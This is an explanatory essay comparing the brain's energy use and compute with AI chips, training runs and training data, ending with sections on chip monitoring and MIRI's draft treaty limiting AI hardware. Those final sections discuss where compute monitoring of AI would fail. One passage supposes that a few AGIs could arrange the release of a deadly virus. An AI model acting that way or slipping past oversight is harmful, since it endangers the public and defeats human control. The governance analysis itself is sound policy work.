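Yang and Armour's tests included the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives contestants three hours to solve 15 problems. A contestant's brain uses 4 Wh in the 12 minutes available for each problem. Among the models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy, depending on the model and the hardware. Adding the energy used by the rest of a data centre, based on Google's ratio, raises the range to 2.6 to 86 Wh. The lowest figure is less than the brain's 4 Wh, and the highest is about 20 times as much. Few contestants solve all 15 problems, so their brains use more than 4 Wh per correct answer.

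Yang and Armour found two small models that generated almost the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy use. Ranking models by token count put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. An energy estimate based only on token count, including the one in the next paragraph, could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 preview wrote 57 million tokens for each ARC puzzle in its larger setting. On the earlier assumptions, this would take 32 hours on one H100. At full power, the chip would use 22 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for a month and a half.

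By 2026, much smaller machines could solve harder puzzles of this kind. The winning program in that year's ARC Prize contest ran on four L4 chips, each with a maximum power of 72 watts, and had about 127 seconds for each grid, so the chips used at most 10 Wh per grid. A person's brain uses 0.8 Wh in the 138 seconds people typically spent on a grid, which makes the brain up to 13 times as efficient. This is one of the fairest comparisons available, because the program and the people had nearly the same time and did roughly the same work.

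The brain can also use less energy than a chip on simple tasks when the software uses the chip inefficiently. In Bahi's database, classifying one picture takes 28 joules, based on tests without batching. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which is 2 joules each even if all the brain's energy use is counted. But the image-recognition network that Carlsmith used needs 10^9 FLOP per picture, which would take an H100 running at peak speed less than a thousandth of a joule.

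### Which energy to count

These comparisons set a 20-watt brain against a chip or a data centre, but other choices of what to count are defensible. Elsworth and colleagues divide the 0.24 Wh used by a Gemini prompt into 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the supporting processors and memory, and 0.02 Wh each for idle machines and for overhead such as cooling. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 Wh, and many published benchmarks include roughly the same things.

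The choices on the human side matter more:

| What counts as the person's energy | Power | Time equal to 0.10 Wh | Time equal to 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy for concentrating | 1 W | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| The whole brain while working | 20 W | 18 seconds | 43 seconds |
| The whole brain, including time off work | 60 W | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |
| The whole body | 100 W | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |
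| Producing food for the whole body | 1,000 W | 0.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The first row counts only the extra 5% or so of energy that the brain uses to concentrate. According to Quanta Magazine, a review of research from several laboratories also supports that figure. The third row attributes all the energy the brain uses in 24 hours to an eight-hour working day, much as Google includes idle machines in its energy figure for each prompt. The last row assumes that farming, processing and transport use ten times as much energy as the food contains. A comparison that includes this energy should also include the fuel used to generate the chip's electricity. If a power station turned half of its fuel's energy into electricity, the chip's share would double, from 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

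The human time equal to one prompt falls by a factor of 400 from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and the largest figure in the table is about 2,400 times the smallest. The most useful comparison is between the whole brain, at 20 watts, and the whole data centre, because both totals include the energy needed to stay ready for work. The 20 watts slightly understates the energy needed to run the brain, since it leaves out what the rest of the body uses to supply the brain with blood and carry away its heat, but cooling and other overhead account for only 8% of Google's total.

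Whether using AI saves energy overall depends little on the energy a person's body uses, because people go on eating and thinking when a model does a task for them. The model's electricity is almost entirely additional, unless the person would otherwise have spent longer at a computer or in a heated office.

### How close the brain is to the physical limits

Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy for erasing a bit, would allow a machine to be much more efficient than the brain. Carlsmith estimates that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. On his figures, the principle would allow a 20-watt computer to perform 10,000 to a million times as many.

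Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that very little of this room is usable, and concluded that the brain is within about a factor of 10 of the limits for a machine of its size that works at normal temperatures. His argument starts with reliability. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). In Cannell's model, a switch that uses so little energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it fails about 1% of the time, and dependable computing needs around 1 eV, 50 times the minimum.

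Cannell then considers the energy needed to move signals, since both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring. He treats a wire or nerve fibre as a row of segments about a nanometre long, roughly the size of a molecule. A signal uses the energy of one bit in every segment it crosses. If that energy is 1 eV, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules). Lower voltages and error correction might reduce this to 10 femtojoules. Wires in real chips use about this much, which Cannell takes as support for his model. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibres. If each carries ten bits a second on average, signalling needs about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if less reliable signals are good enough.

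A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the synapse's strength using moving ions, whose random motion makes the result less precise. Cannell calculated that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 ions for each multiplication, at roughly 0.1 eV per ion. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, the brain would need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

In Cannell's model, wiring and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, while the brain actually uses 10 to 20 watts. By this estimate, the brain uses 5 to 100 times the minimum, so "within an order of magnitude" is true only at the lower end of this range.

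A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy. Cannell accepted this but argued that heat limits how far a brain could shrink. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvins, or 900°C. This part of the argument is weak because his formula is for objects that lose heat only by radiation, while blood carries heat out of a brain, as air or water does for a chip.

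His calculation of wiring energy helps explain why the brain uses less energy per operation. On a GPU, the parameters sit about 3 centimetres from the arithmetic units. One pass through a network the size of the brain would require moving 10^15 bits that far, which would take 3,000 joules. At 100 passes a second, the power would be 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each synapse's strength in the synapse and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times less data.

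### The objections and the prize contest

In 2023, Cannell used his analysis to dispute Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. The commenter DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell had confused the limits of physics with the limits of current engineering.

DaemonicSigil disputed each part of the argument. A reliable switch may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only Landauer's 0.02 eV has to become heat. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of using noisy ions. By DaemonicSigil's reckoning, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 eV with Cannell's method and less than 0.32 eV digitally. Existing multiplier designs, which erase about 512 bits, would need about 10 eV at the Landauer minimum,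 600 times less than Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that recovering a bit's energy requires "reversible" computing, which works without erasing information and is something almost nobody is trying to build. Brains and ordinary chips both turn that energy into heat. He conceded that he should have referred to "limits for conventional computation" and that exotic machines could eventually do better. This is a large concession, because his claim then depends on which machines engineers will manage to build, rather than on physics alone.

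In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes challenged the figure for wires even in conventional chips. He explained that chips waste energy on their wires because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry the same bit at 0.7 millivolts with the signal still well above the electrical noise. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so using 700 times the necessary voltage loses about 500,000 times the necessary energy.

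To avoid the waste, engineers would need billions of tiny devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor, or a new kind of switch that responds to a millivolt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these ideas, including tiny mechanical switches, but Byrnes did not expect to see them in commercial chips soon. He also conceded that his own estimate for ordinary wires is close to Cannell's number, and called the agreement a "remarkable coincidence". Cannell's figure may thus fairly describe chips as companies build them, even if the theory behind it is wrong.

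Following a suggestion by Erdil, a commenter named spxtr tested the supposed minimum against a real coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts over 100 metres of the cable, which could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. Each bit therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10. This shows that the figure isn't a physical minimum for all wires. But the cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip or a brain, and Cannell's argument was about dense wiring.

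Some of Carlsmith's advisers had earlier taken a view similar to the critics'. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. One of Riedel's examples was that cells may use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's analysis impressive but could not judge it, announced the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* in April 2023. The contest drew more than 100 detailed comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Erdil won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman, chose the winners for bringing new and substantial technical arguments, so the result was not an expert ruling on who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's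 views, but the debate left him much more sceptical, and he judged the model of nanometre segments "likely invalid". He still thought Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible and important.

After the debate, there is little support for the claim that physics prevents a machine from greatly exceeding the brain's efficiency. The narrower claim that this will be hard to do with conventional wires and switches is still plausible. Even the critics offered no practical design that would avoid the losses.

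### Brain-inspired chips

Engineers are trying to close the energy gap by copying some of the brain's methods. Neuromorphic chips keep memory close to the arithmetic units and compute only when a signal arrives, much as a synapse does nothing until it receives a spike.

By September 2026, companies were selling neuromorphic chips mainly for cameras and sensors, according to *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, 2026). In an event camera, each pixel sends data only when the light it receives changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. Operators have used these cameras to track debris in space, where power is scarce. The Australian company BrainChip sells a low-power processor for similar jobs. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to take over particular tasks and work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

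These products use little power partly because they do much smaller jobs than a language model. Their power consumption therefore doesn't show how many joules a neuromorphic machine would need per word, or whether it could reason on 20 watts.

Olin-Ammentorp doubts that more energy-efficient multiplication is the best goal for this research, since the large chip makers already work on it intensively. More promising aims would be dense, cheap memory next to the arithmetic units, chips that learn while they work, and ways to avoid converting signals between analogue and digital form. Better memory would help most where batching is impossible. In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 with one user used about 30 times as much energy per word as one with 100 users, nearly all of it to fetch parameters. A robot that runs its own model has only one user, and a chip that stored the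 parameters where it used them could avoid most of that energy use.

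## The compute and data needed to learn

Brains and models both have to learn before they can do useful work. A 31-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, that person's brain has performed about 10^24 FLOP, and Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. These totals include all the person's learning, but also sleep, breathing and everything else the brain does, because nobody knows how to separate learning from the rest.

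### Training runs measured in lifetimes

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 2 to predict the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. This took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a third of the lifetime budget, and later models took far more.

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes of brain computation. The estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

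Anthropic's models have taken less compute to train than outsiders assumed. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its attempts are scored. Epoch AI had earlier made a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model.

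The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, commented that the statement is consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. He used 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Brain lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
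| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 100 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

On the central estimate, training a leading model takes up to a few hundred times as much compute as a person uses to learn. If the brain's compute is at the top of Carlsmith's range, most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less compute than a person uses by age 31. If it is at the bottom, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use as much compute as 10,000 such lifetimes.

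The totals cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A larger training run does not reliably produce a better model either. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other developer had used, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods.

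### What the extra compute buys

A general-purpose model can write in dozens of languages, use most common programming languages, and answer specialist questions about medicine, law and physics. No single person has time to learn all of this to a professional standard. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has learned as much as 50 specialists know. If its training used 100 lifetimes of compute, that is two lifetimes per specialist, and much of the gap disappears.

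That calculation favors the model in one respect, because it omits the 31-year-old's ability to drive, cook, read a stranger's mood, and get noticeably better at an unfamiliar job within a month. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes considers this last ability the most important difference, arguing that people outperform AI mainly at "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out". A model's breadth is weak evidence of how efficiently it would learn one new thing.

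### Words a person meets and words a model reads

The gap in data is much larger than the gap in compute. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to research cited by the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Over 20 years, that comes to 40 to 140 million words. Reading for an hour a day for ten years would add about 50 million, so 200 million is a generous estimate of the words a young adult has heard and read.

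DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is 55,000 times as many words as the young adult has encountered. Someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need 88,000 years to read them all.

V3's training took only about as much compute as three lifetimes of brain activity, so the brain must do far more computation per word. A person who encounters 200 million words in 10^9 seconds has five seconds of brain time for each, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP. V3 used 3 × 10^11 FLOP per word in training, about 1/17,000 as much. The brain spends most of those five seconds' computation on things other than language, but the comparison suggests that people may learn from less text partly because they process it more thoroughly.

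### The rest of what a child takes in

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects that counting words leaves out nearly everything a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries one byte a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes alone. The 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3, at roughly four characters each, hold 6 × 10^13 bytes, which is less than the child has received by this estimate.

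Children born blind don't need far more words than sighted children to learn language, which suggests that sight isn't what makes people such efficient learners of it. Their first words often come some months late, but most soon catch up. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Landau and Gleitman studied a blind girl who used "look" and "see" sensibly from an early age. She had worked out a meaning for "look" that suited her own way of exploring things. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upward with her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces.

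Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language on about the same timetable as hearing children learn speech. But those who have no access to a usable language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even after decades of signing. Although they received the usual amount of visual data, it did not make up for the missing language.

So visual data probably explains little of the gap in learning *language*. LeCun's point is stronger for knowledge of the physical world, which a model trained on text has to infer from descriptions. A blind child still has touch, hearing and people who answer when spoken to, all of which a model lacks during pretraining.

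### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM contest lets entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by the start of adolescence. The winning entries in the first contest, in 2023, outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The organisers' tests mostly covered grammar and simple language understanding. The 2025 contest limited how many times a model could go through its text and added a category in which models learned from the feedback of larger ones. This category imitates childhood imperfectly, because the larger models were trained on far more text than any parent has read. Some 2025 entries beat the best methods of earlier years.

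These results show that English grammar does not take trillions of words to learn. The small models all still fall short of a 12-year-old, mainly in holding a conversation and solving problems.

Developers can also reduce the data they need by using more compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues assumed unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. They trained much larger models than usual on the same text many times, limited how much the models memorised, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that a standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the result. In 2026 the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest limited to 100 million tokens, reported a tenfold saving in data from a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total.

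That is 180 parameters for every token, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than one. The brain's ratio is far higher, with 10^14 synapses for perhaps 200 million words. This fits the earlier suggestion that the brain's seemingly wasteful number of synapses helps it learn from little data. But a tenfold saving is small compared with a 55,000-fold gap, and nobody has shown that the method keeps working that far.

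### Whether evolution counts as training

Evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and some people think estimates of the compute needed for human learning should include that history. The usual figure for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a given time, mostly those of tiny worm-like animals, together performed about 10^25 FLOP/s for roughly a billion years.

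If evolution's 10^41 FLOP counts as part of a person's learning, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^15 times less compute than a person, rather than a hundred times more. Dividing evolution's total among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived still leaves 10^30 FLOP each, 10,000 times more than the training run.

Byrnes rejects this accounting. He compares the genome to the source code of a learning program and a single life to the training run. The genome's size supports this view. It has about 3 billion letters, which a computer can store in 750 megabytes, while the brain has 10^14 synapses. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each connection, so most of what an adult knows, such as a language, must come from experience.

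The opposing view is that evolution did much of the brain's learning in advance. Foals can walk within hours of birth, which shows that genes can supply skills ready-made. The genome's 750 megabytes also have room for plenty of innate guidance about what to notice and how to learn, since the program that defines and trains a language model can fit into a few thousand lines. Byrnes still expects a small team to find the essentials by trial and error.

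The figure of 10^41 is not a useful estimate of the computation needed to rediscover the brain's design, though how much of that design is hard to rediscover remains an open question. Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and most of those worm-like animals were computing how to find food. Yudkowsky similarly objected to Cotra's approach because engineers will not use computation the way evolution did. A comparison that counts evolution on the human side should also count, on the AI side, decades of AI research, the experiments behind each training run and the human lives that went into writing the training text.

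### The cost of raising an engineer

Training takes more computation than use for people as well as for models. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work, because it takes 20 years. For AI, he cites a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio might be "several hundred million". Karnofsky was extrapolating from language models to a future system with human-level ability.

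At Epoch AI's median of 2.7 million tokens per working day, and 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a present-day model uses 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to do 250 days of work. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 700,000 times as much. This ratio is well below Karnofsky's figure, but 37,000 times the engineer's ratio of 20.

Training compute explains only part of this 37,000-fold difference. Training the model took about 160 times as much compute as the engineer's brain used in 20 years, and the model's year of work took about 230 times less compute than a year of the engineer's brain. Multiplying these two ratios gives 37,000. The second ratio holds only for tasks the model can do, and it counts the engineer's brain compute on nights and weekends.

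The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that people learn for far too short a time given the size of their brains. According to a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla project, a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2 × 10^15 tokens. At ten tokens' worth of experience a second, that would take about 6 million years. Early humans died of other causes long before that, so evolution was limited to a much shorter learning period.

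Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's real capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. If it is equivalent to 10^11 parameters, the same rule gives about 6,000 years. People also plateau in many skills, which is odd if they are all drastically undertrained, though he notes that other effects of age complicate this evidence. The cortex also probably learns by a different method, so a rule derived from language models may not apply to it. He offers little explanation of his own beyond "different algorithms are different".

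Another reason is that a company can run any number of copies of a trained model, whereas an engineer's education serves only one engineer. Longer training is therefore worthwhile if it makes each copy cheaper to run or more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's users consumed about 10^25 FLOP a day, which adds up to the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run in ten days. Divided among the 7 million "digital workers" in that estimate, such a run comes to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP each, about 40,000 times less than the engineer's upbringing took.

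### Energy to train a model or a person

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended AI's electricity use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). How much energy that takes depends on what one includes, as with energy per task.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours and cost $490 million. To estimate the energy, it multiplies 246 million hours of H100 time by 700 watts per chip, doubles the result to account for other hardware, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and takes three quarters of the total because chips rarely draw full power. The inputs are not fully consistent, because the chips would have had to average 56% of their 16-bit peak to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, and Epoch AI usually assumes 30 to 50% for training.

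| What counts as the person's energy | Energy over 31 years | People who use as much as Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| The brain, at 20 W | 5.6 MWh | 56,000 |
| The whole body, at 100 W | 28 MWh | 11,000 |
| All the energy an average American uses | 2,600 MWh | 120 |

The last row includes heating, transport and industry, and it counts fuel as well as electricity. The 120 would at least roughly double if it included the gas that xAI burned to generate Grok 4's power.

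Altman's comparison therefore works only if a person's energy use includes everything that supports a modern life, or if many users share the model. Dividing 310 gigawatt-hours among 7 million digital workers gives 44 kilowatt-hours each, enough to run a brain for three months.

### How fast better methods reduce the cost

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

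Language models are harder to track because tests wear out. A test that separated the models of 2020 is trivial for those of 2026, and the hardest current tests would have given every early model a zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and tests on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests overlap, it can compare two models that never took the same one. They could then ask how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability, and arrived at about sixfold a year.

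Other estimates are lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they did not test reinforcement learning, so they may have missed much of the progress at the frontier.

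| Estimate | Yearly saving | Years to remove a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 1.7-fold | 8.5 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 7.3 |
| Patel's rate in the interview with Dylan Patel | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 |

At the sixfold rate, developers could use one brain lifetime of compute to train a model as capable as the 10^26-FLOP Claude models by mid-2029. Grok 4's 500-fold gap would take about three and a half years to close. The uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate matters more than the choice of rate, since the gap could already be zero or could be 10,000-fold.

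Developers will probably not use the savings to train their best models with less compute. So far they have mostly combined better methods with more compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs have moved away from human levels, from a third of a lifetime's compute for GPT-3 to 500 lifetimes for Grok 4. Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,500 lifetimes. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts growth in "effective compute" at about 15-fold a year, meaning that more compute and better methods together improve models as much as a 15-fold increase in scale would without new methods.

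Some of the savings may also be smaller than they appear. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, the small model seems to need little compute because the total leaves out the compute used for the large one. Good data can save compute only once, so companies can't keep finding twelvefold improvements in the same web pages. A saving in compute also doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of text a model needs, which is where the gap between models and people is widest.

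Measured capability is not a stable measure either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains, but nobody knows how much it can improve a model at a given cost. The same article cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's progress at predicting text has been four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without a similar jump in capabilities.

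Progress could also speed up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models appeared. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to accelerate algorithmic research even if training runs stop growing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Redwood Research's median guess, in a post it calls unusually speculative, is that a company that fully automated its AI research would gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap would close in about four months. Progress need not stop at the brain's level, since Carlsmith's figure is not a minimum.

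## What the comparison means for limits on AI chips

Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on finding and counting chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and the power it draws, so governments could locate and inspect it. But if a dangerous human-level system could run on one H100 or a gaming PC, inspectors could watch every large data centre in the world and still miss it.

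### Byrnes's case that monitoring may fail

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes's first reason for estimating how much computing power AGI needs is that the answer affects whether regulation and monitoring could stop anyone from ever building a dangerous AGI, as some people hope. He finds that more plausible if AGI needs thousands of high-end chips than if it needs one gaming PC. By early 2023, NVIDIA had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, apparently mostly to individuals. If Byrnes is right that one such card is probably enough, governments could not control AGI without "totalitarian-level surveillance".

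Byrnes applies the same point to the "compute overhang", the stock of chips that AGI could use as soon as someone invents it. Altman and others have argued that inventing AGI sooner would be safer because this stock is still growing. Byrnes gives the argument little weight, because if one gaming card is enough to run AGI, it has long been too late to avoid a large overhang.

Training might still need a large cluster even if running the finished system did not. If the ratio of training computation to running computation were as low as it is for a human engineer, people could also train AGI on hardware that nobody can trace. If the ratio were as high as Karnofsky suggested, only a few organisations could do the training, and governments could watch them. Byrnes doubts that watching them would help for long, because someone would eventually leak a trained model's parameters, and modifying a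 model takes far less computation than training one.

One objection is that if a gaming PC could run an AGI as capable as von Neumann, a data centre could run a much smarter one, and its owners might use it to protect everyone else from careless people with gaming PCs. Byrnes replies that the owners might not try, or might fail. Today's institutions employ many clever people but still have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also thinks that one or a few AGIs at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the release of a deadly new virus, even if stronger systems existed elsewhere.

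Another objection is that the first AGI will probably be so inefficient that it needs one of the world's largest clusters. Byrnes answers that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the method first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some historical support to the objection, citing a review by University of Chicago researchers who found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Governments may therefore have a good chance of spotting the first AGI, but later versions could still become efficient enough to run on a gaming PC.

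### The 16-chip proposal

The most detailed plan to limit chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

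| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve; subject to monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

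Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The 16-H100 cap therefore equals the capacity of roughly 50 to 160 home computers, far more than a single gaming PC has.

The training limit is much stricter by current standards. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 500 times that amount. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale without a special exemption, such as one for medical technology.

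A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds pointed out that existing laws set theirs much higher. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. Neither law bans training above its threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two proposed treaties with thresholds closer to MIRI's, which would let only a joint international institution develop models above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP.

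### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limiting what models can do would be better than limiting the compute used to train them. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late, whereas they can estimate the compute in advance.

MIRI acknowledges that "nobody knows" how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and calls the choice of 10^24 a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the limit below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025, although it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. The lower limit also left room for algorithms to improve, since MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect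 one or two years later.

The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless. The cap of 16 chips is a compromise between safety and what governments can find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16.

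Even a limit of 16 may be too high. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the book gave 8 as a clearly safe number. Scher and colleagues also mention 8 as a possible future limit.

MIRI's explanation of the thresholds does not cite any estimate of the brain's computing power. But Scher and colleagues do point out that today's models need far more data than a person does, which suggests to them that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

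### Sixteen chips measured in brains

The brain estimate can show what MIRI's limits would allow, although MIRI did not use the brain to set them. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, eight times Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. MIRI assumes 8-bit precision, which halves the training time.

| Training compute | Time for one brain | 16 H100s at 16 bits | 16 H100s at 8 bits |
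|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 28 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 months | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 31.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,170 years | 400 years | 200 years |

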